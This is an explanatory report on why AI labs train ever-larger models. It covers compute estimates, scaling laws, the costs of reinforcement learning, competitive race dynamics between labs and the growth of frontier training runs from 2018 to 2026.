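# Why AI Labs Train Ever-Larger Models: Benchmarks, Prestige and Competition

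## Training runs and the rewards for making them larger

AI companies train a model by having a computer work through a large body of data and adjust the model a little at each step. The amount of calculation used to train the most capable language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The developers with the most computing power are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta and SpaceXAI (Grok). A developer whose best model is among the most capable is called a frontier lab.

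A lab may pay for a larger training run because it wants a better model or a higher place in a public ranking. It may also want researchers, customers or investors to choose it over a rival, or it may fear falling behind. Only some of these rewards depend on outperforming other labs.

### What happens in a training run

A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. The model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model processes text as tokens (short words, or parts of longer ones) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

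The result can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers then post-train it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes this process in fair detail. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks, receives a score, and is adjusted to favor whatever scored well. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

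Inference is running a finished model, whether to answer customers or to write code or produce training data for the lab itself. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of similar work, because the model has to produce attempts before anything can score them.

### Counting the operations

"Compute" means the amount of calculation a task uses or, more loosely, the chips that supply it. The unit for training runs is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as one addition or one multiplication. For pretraining there is a rule of thumb:

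compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying how models improve with size, breaks down the 6 FLOP per parameter per token used in training. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error to calculate the adjustments takes twice as many, another 4.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts": for any one token it uses only 49 billion of them. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. So:

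6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate uses V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters because the idle ones do no arithmetic. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which applies the rule to a list of open models, also counts only active parameters. Using all 1.6 trillion would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is about 33 times too high and would place V4-Pro in the same class as SpaceXAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ and lists it as the largest known run.

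The rule is rough because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a passage, which grows with the passage's length. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, instead adds up every major operation and gets 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the version with 70 billion parameters. The rule also has to change for RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each attempt, a second for a reference copy of the model to evaluate it, and the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the learning itself, which makes about 10 in total.

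Even so, RL was cheap at first. The RL stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that unsettled stock markets in January 2025, cost about $294,000 in compute, according to a peer-reviewed account cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that RL for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. Neither figure is a reliable guide to a run in late 2026.

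Converting FLOP into dollars takes a few more assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the FLOP count by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. For Chinese developers, they assume an Nvidia H800 that has a theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, achieves 15% to 35% of that in pretraining, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those numbers, V4-Pro's pretraining would have cost between $12 million and $55 million. In such estimates, the FLOP count is much more certain than the price.

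### One run, all research, all compute

People who talk about what a lab "spends on training" may mean any of three amounts, and the gaps between them are large.

The final training run, which produces the named model, is the smallest of three measures of a lab's compute. Denain and Wu count both pretraining and post-training as part of it. R&D compute includes the final run as well as smaller trial runs, the generation of training data, basic research, and models that are never released. Total compute also includes inference for customers.

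Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, a tenth of the R&D compute spending and 7% of R&D and inference compute spending combined. The estimates are based on press reports of investor documents, which were partly projections, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI spread its research costs over. Better evidence came in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu matched this spending to the companies' published models. Final runs came to 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one video model whose cost is very uncertain.

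The sample is only three companies, but they differ greatly in size and the result is in the same direction for each. The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of the computation is probably higher than its share of spending.

The three amounts need not move together. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, while data center construction continued. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between R&D and inference, whereas R&D had the larger share the year before. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports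 that the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. That total doesn't show the size of any single training run, because a lab with fast-growing sales would spend more and more on compute even if it never trained a larger model again.

The distinction also matters for the cost of leading. If most R&D compute goes into finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer from the leader can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. In their data, MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, so the question is open.

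### Who decides, and what they get out of it

There is little public evidence about who inside a lab orders a particular training run, but there is more about who controls the companies and their budgets.

Executives set the compute budget. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure. Before committing to a large run, executives can consult scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict a model's performance from its compute, data and parameters. They stand to gain a more valuable company and a stronger position against rivals, and at some labs they are very hard to overrule. At Anthropic, for example, ordinary shareholders could not vote down a training run. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*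 (2026), filed for its stock market listing, provides for a company of the seven co-founders to hold 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose a majority of the board.

Research leads argue for training runs to their superiors. For them, compute is a working condition, because without it they cannot test their ideas at the scale that matters. Mark Zuckerberg used it to recruit for Meta's new lab in 2025, promising "industry-leading levels of compute" along with very large pay packages.

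Investors do not always reward spending on compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares was weakening in April 2026 because of its heavy compute bills, while Anthropic had a reputation for discipline. Yet OpenAI was presenting the same spending to investors as its great advantage over Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the newsletter writer taekim. Both views can be reasonable, because a lab that buys too little compute turns customers away, and one that buys too much may be unable to pay for it.

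OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud suppliers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and some suppliers also receive a share of sales. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its revenue, as their share of sales made through them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Some suppliers are also competitors. SpaceXAI, which trains Grok, rents an entire data center to Anthropic. Suppliers have no particular reason to care whether their chips are used to train a model or answer customers, so they benefit from larger training runs only so far as those runs keep total compute use growing.

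Contracts with compute suppliers also affect the decision to train a larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's compute commitments as totaling roughly $800 billion. Williams (2026) points out in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to earn that back. Once a lab has signed contracts like these, it owes the money however it uses the chips. A larger run then means giving up whatever else the chips could have done in those months, such as serving customers. If customer demand falls short, the lab gives up less, and a very large run may look attractive.

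### Absolute and positional rewards

A reward is absolute if it depends only on what a lab's own model can do, and positional if it depends on being ahead of other labs, in which case one lab's gain is another's loss.

Suppose two labs have equally good models. First place is worth 10, which they split if they tie. Each lab must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to make its next run the same size as the last or ten times larger. The larger run costs an extra 3 and wins first place if the other lab keeps its run the same size. Each cell of the table lists Lab A's payoff first.

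| | Lab B: same size | Lab B: ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A: same size** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Lab A: ten times larger** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by going larger whether B stays put (7 against 5) or goes larger too (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both go larger and end up still tied, each 3 points worse off than if both had stayed put. Both would prefer the top left cell, but neither can get there alone.

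Training a larger model is worth half the prize to a lab whatever its rival does, because it turns a loss into a tie or a tie into a win. Both labs therefore escalate as long as the extra cost is less than half the prize. They then face the same choice again at a higher cost. If the next tenfold step costs 30 and the prize is still 10, the race ends there, but it continues if the prize has grown enough too.

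Suppose that, instead of competing for the prize, each lab receives 5 if its model does some task well enough, such as processing invoices without mistakes. If both models can already do it, a larger run only reduces a lab's payoff from 5 to 2, whatever its rival does. If neither can, but a run ten times larger would get them there, both labs will pay for that run once and then have no reason to pay for another. But some absolute rewards have no such threshold. If every improvement opens up further tasks that someone will pay for, a lab might keep enlarging its runs even if it had no rivals.

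The table leaves out the risk and imperfect information that formal race models include. It also doesn't show that labs can get ahead by means other than size, as OpenAI evidently meant to when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor.

Real rewards are also harder than invented ones to classify as absolute or relative. Customers pay a lab to have a job done, but how much they will pay depends on who else can do it. Epoch AI finds that open models small enough for a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, so a lab whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep its market advantage for long. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do the work of improving AI. On that view, even a good model's revenue depends partly on staying ahead of rivals.

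To classify each reward, from a benchmark score to a compute contract, we can ask whether a lab would still receive it if every lab kept its training runs at today's size. If so, the lab can decide on its own that it has spent enough. Otherwise, that decision depends on what the other labs do.

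## What ten times more compute buys

Most of the rewards that labs compete for go to the labs with better models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress at the frontier. Compute is the easiest to buy. A lab can order chips and know roughly when they will arrive, but it can't schedule the discovery of a better algorithm. Compute also helps with the other two, because researchers use it to test algorithms and generate training data. Since 2020, labs have also had formulas for estimating how much a model will improve with more compute.

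### The scaling law

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, so the basic measure of a model is how badly it predicts. For each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower is better. A scaling law relates the loss to compute:

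L = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The rest of the loss is reducible. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

Ten times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that α is small in many language-model experiments. If α is 0.05, ten times more compute leaves 89% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of the reducible loss that remains, so each one requires ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less.

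The figure of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI study by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues that made these formulas famous. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude of compute. Their formula had no floor, so the 11% was a share of the whole loss. They knew the trend had to level off eventually, and they estimated that it would break down by about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about eleven times that much compute.

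The predicted breakdown came from their advice on data. Given ten times more compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more tokens, so a large enough model would eventually run short of text to learn from. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Correcting the ratio of parameters to tokens raised the score without more training compute, but a lab can make that correction only once.

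Hoffmann and colleagues gave parameters (N) and tokens (D) separate terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If a lab divides its compute in the best way, the two terms shrink together and the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a graph and found that the published values for this formula were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, which makes the compute exponent about 0.18. With that exponent, ten times more compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times as much compute.

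That percentage is much larger than 11%, but it applies only to the reducible part of the loss, and most of the loss is irreducible. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times more compute would lower the total to 1.92, and another ten times would lower it to 1.89. The first step requires an extra nine times Chinchilla's compute and lowers the total by less than 3%.

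A 3% change may matter more than it appears to. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor is more meaningful, and that small changes in it could reflect large changes in ability. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the parameter and token terms interact. On one large set of runs, this version cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds, though it hardly improved the most distant predictions.

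### Reinforcement learning and inference

These formulas describe pretraining. Reinforcement learning has a different curve, because a model can't solve more than 100% of its practice problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly in math, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

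C_mid is the amount of RL compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model has made 91% of its gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. Past that point, more compute adds almost nothing, but a better method can raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% by computing the model's last layer at higher precision.

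RL is also harder to forecast than pretraining, and its forecasts have covered much smaller increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports reliable predictions in math up to about twice the compute, with more error in coding and planning.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL was a poor use of compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times more inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer, its score on a math competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Labs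 had been able to make such large increases because they started from almost nothing. Making RL ten times larger adds only about 9% to total training compute when RL is 1% the size of pretraining, but it makes the total 5.5 times larger when the two are equal.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes from a handful of points on charts with unnumbered compute axes, and that RL methods have probably improved a lot since. Khatri and colleagues' method, for example, had more than twice the slope of a common older one. Ord expected low-compute gains from RL to end after roughly one more tenfold increase. By November 2026 they had not visibly run out. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen at a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.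 The index doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning, so it can't show how efficient RL is.

Large pretraining runs are still necessary when labs use RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports experiments with small models that learned chess. Models with more pretraining performed better at the start of RL and improved faster during it. As the total compute budget grew, the best share to use for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Nobody outside the labs has run this experiment at frontier scale, though a test on a math model with a billion parameters showed the same benefit from longer pretraining.

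Longer reasoning is an alternative to a larger training run. But a lab pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model, so the more customers it has, the more it gains by putting the compute into training. This is also why many developers now ignore Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Developers therefore train small models on far more text than this ratio would give them, which makes the training run larger without making the model larger.

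### What 809 models show

Customers and leaderboards don't reward low loss directly. They care about what a model can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the effect of compute on test scores instead. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute with the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, corrected for lucky guesses. Then they fitted this equation:

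ln(p/(1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here p is the score as a fraction. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50% and has no upper limit, even though the score can't exceed 100%. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, and the developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same compute (its "secret sauce"). The remainder is specific to the individual model.

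Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The middle column below shows the results for a model that scores 50%. The right column uses 0.47, the coefficient Mertens and colleagues found when they looked only at the larger models from major developers.

| Training compute | Score, at 0.79 per tenfold step | Score, at 0.47 per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 69% | 61% |
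| 100 times | 83% | 72% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 80% |

In the middle column, the first step adds 19 points, the second 14 and the third 8. If the first step costs $100 million, the third costs $10 billion at the same price per FLOP. A lab would pay that only if the last few points were worth far more to it than the first ones, or if it expected a larger gain on a benchmark with more room for improvement.

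Across all 809 models, compute explains only about 32% of the variation in scores. The remainder term accounts for 47%, and the period and developer terms account for the rest. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The results are compatible because they measure different things. The 32% describes differences among a large, mixed collection of models, many of them small. The frontier figure is based on only two models, the best of the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and the best of the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). The researchers divided each model's performance among the terms of the equation, and compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

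The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By the researchers' figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold, which should have added 2.9 on its own. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. Lower relative efficiency subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 was for a Meta model.

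The 5,000-fold increase is doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai as inputs. They arrive at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at 35% of their theoretical speed would have performed only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If we use that figure, compute adds 2.2 to the log-odds rather than 2.9. If we also use the lower coefficient of 0.47, compute adds 1.3, about half of the actual gain. That last estimate is probably too low, because errors in the compute data tend to push the coefficient down, and the data are worst for large proprietary models.

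Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The top model was then DeepSeek-V3, and compute was still the largest contributor. But their table for this check contains a mistake. The contributions sum to 1.2, the stated total is 2.5, and the scores imply 1.8. In a second check, on hard math problems, compute's share at the frontier was 73–75%. It seems safe to conclude that compute was the largest single cause of better frontier scores in those years, but not that its share was 88%.

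### Do labs have to scale?

The regression describes what labs did, so it can't show that training larger models is the only way to reach the frontier. Labs increased compute enormously, while shared algorithmic progress over the same period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. An input that grows by a factor of hundreds or thousands will account for most of the improvement even if labs could have achieved much of it in other ways. Labs presumably also give their most expensive runs their best data and most experienced staff, which would inflate the estimated effect of compute.

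Efficiency varies a great deal even within one company. After allowing for release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a developer's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. That gap equals 1.3 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 78%, which is more than a tenfold larger run would do. Better management could not close all of it, because the gap includes errors in the compute estimates and models built for purposes other than scoring well on tests. On the math test the gap was 186-fold, probably because some developers had aimed at math and others had not. Still, if a lab controls even a small part of the gap, it can raise scores without training larger models.

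OpenAI's recent history supports this. GPT-4.5 was a very large run, but in Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a smaller run, relied more on post-training, and spent more on research into other ways to improve its models. Its spending on R&D compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

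A stronger argument for scale is that better algorithms may need it. An earlier study estimated that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual innovations from a small model and measured how much worse it performed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They found much of the rest by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, and the advantage kept growing.

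By their reconstruction, the transformer and the change in how labs divide compute between parameters and tokens account for 88% of the gains (measured on a logarithmic scale). Both help more in larger runs, so a lab that discovers a better algorithm may have more reason to buy compute, because the algorithm makes each additional chip more useful. The evidence is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. If the extrapolation holds, some of what Mertens and colleagues count as shared progress also depended on scale, and labs with little compute benefited less from the field's best ideas than one would infer from the headline numbers.

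None of this data covers the models labs are training now. Mertens and colleagues' sample ends in March 2025, and they left out ten reasoning models because they lacked figures for the compute those models use while reasoning. When they included those models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. The 0.79 figure is therefore a poor guide to what another tenfold increase in RL would achieve in late 2026.

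### Why predictability attracts money

Even an unimpressive return can attract investment if people can estimate it in advance. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made this argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). A lab can use a scaling law to predict what it will cost to reach a given loss. If something valuable improves smoothly as loss falls, the lab can estimate the return as well. It can estimate neither for speculative research, which may take any amount of money and produce nothing. They write that scaling laws "de-risk" large models and make the spending easier to justify inside a large institution.

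OpenAI correctly predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance by training a series of small models, which together used about 0.1% of the full model's resources, and drawing a curve through their results. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes such forecasts as a powerful tool for driving investment, because a team can propose a project costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident that it will work. Someone with a new idea can rarely offer a comparable forecast, and a small experiment may not help. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL methods that looked better at low compute were worse at high compute, so even a fair trial of an idea can require a large budget.

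Labs can forecast a larger model's loss much better than they can forecast any particular skill. Ganguli and colleagues report how well different sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, added three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Nobody looking at the small versions would have predicted that jump. An executive who approves a large training run is paying for a fairly certain average improvement, plus unknown abilities that may or may not be worth selling. The model can disappoint even when a lab has spent heavily on it, as GPT-4.5 did.

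The formulas are also public, so they give no lab a lasting advantage. A rival can make the same calculation and show it to the same kind of investor.

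## How training runs grew from 2018 to 2026

Labs boasted about their models' parameter counts before they boasted about computing power. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. In February 2020, Microsoft introduced Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion. NVIDIA's article about it was headlined *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model*. GPT-3 followed less than four months later with ten times as many parameters, and Google's Switch Transformer soon reached 1.6 trillion. KDnuggets' *Five Key Facts About Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) remarked that a new milestone seemed to come every other month.

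### The contest over parameter counts

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed lab, set the next record in June 2021 with Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters and came less than three months after the first version. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reported that BAAI's leaders could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI. Du also thought that big numbers attracted attention, which helped with hiring and business. BAAI's principal, Huang Tiejun, gave a commercial reason for building big models, saying that only the few biggest and best would ever reach the market.

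Tsinghua University, whose professor Jie Tang led the project, called Wu Dao the world's largest language model. Four months later, Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* announced the "largest and the most powerful monolithic transformer language model", with less than a third as many parameters. Both could claim to be the largest because Wu Dao was a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Megatron-Turing was monolithic, meaning it used all 530 billion parameters for every token.

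The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a better idea of how much these models took to train.

| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
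| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Wu Dao can't go in the table because the rule uses the number of parameters active for each token, and the launch coverage gave only the total. The contest over total parameters was flawed because a lab could win it by adding experts that sat idle most of the time, or by training a larger model on fewer tokens with the same compute.

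Chinchilla, the smaller model that DeepMind trained for longer, made a large parameter count less prestigious. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that it outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing, the last of which was more than seven times its size. After that, a very high count could mean that a lab had divided its compute badly between model size and training data. Google still advertised PaLM's 540 billion parameters a few days later. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published neither the model's size nor its training compute, and gave competition as one of its reasons.

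The contest over parameter counts is good evidence that labs wanted to be first, but weaker evidence that this desire made them spend more, since adding parameters cost little.

### Fivefold a year

Training compute is harder to inflate. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The estimate is based on the trend among models that were among the five largest at their release. The cost of training has grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because a dollar buys more computation each year.

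This growth came from better chips, more of them, and longer runs. Turing-NLG was trained on 256 chips. At the speed Microsoft and Nvidia measured for Megatron-Turing, 3,360 newer chips would have processed that model's 270 billion training tokens in about five weeks. GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites.

Longer runs can't contribute for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018. The limit comes from a trade-off. Suppose a lab needs a model by a certain date. If it starts T years ahead, it gets T years of calculation, but with the chips and algorithms of T years earlier. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

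T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A lab planning a longer run would do better to start later. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, labs will need more or better chips to put more compute into a run.

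### A record that less than doubled

Recent record runs have fallen below the trend of fivefold annual growth. SpaceXAI released Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in July 2025, and the next model known to have used more came 14 months later. In December 2026, Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1.9 times Grok 4's total, whereas fivefold annual growth would have taken the record past 3 × 10²⁷ in those 14 months.

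Missing data may explain part of the gap. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI counts as notable have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The seven largest known runs all belong to OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Meta and Google, and none to Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also describes training compute data since 2024 as scarce. To find undisclosed runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI has searched for models that score at least as well as ones known to be that large. This search could easily miss a very large run that produced a mediocre model.

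The estimate for Astra is at least consistent with what OpenAI has disclosed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's largest run and used more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. Each chip has a theoretical peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 of them would take a little over four months to perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI hasn't published the length of the run. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions major investment in pretraining and reinforcement learning but gives no amount.

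Labs now keep parameter counts secret but announce chip counts. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's architecture but volunteered that it was the first OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the number and said there were plans for 400,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Chip counts leave out how long the chips ran and how well the lab used them.

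OpenAI's flagship models had been growing more slowly than the trend for some time. GPT-4's training run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming its 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips ran at a third of their theoretical speed. Astra used about 45 times as much three and a half years later, an increase of about threefold a year. OpenAI used to multiply training compute by roughly 100 with each whole-number generation of GPT, so two more such generations after GPT-4 would have meant a 10,000-fold increase.

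*AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds an even sharper slowdown among notable models overall, whose median training compute rose 48-fold in 2024 but only 1.35-fold in 2025. A 48-fold jump in the median in one year suggests that the mix of models in the sample changed a lot, so neither figure measures growth at any particular lab.

### Why OpenAI trained a smaller model in 2025

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that the largest models were no longer the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and didn't clearly outperform them. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably an attempt at GPT-5. The model OpenAI named GPT-5 came out that August and was likely the first whole-number GPT to use less training compute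 than the model before it.

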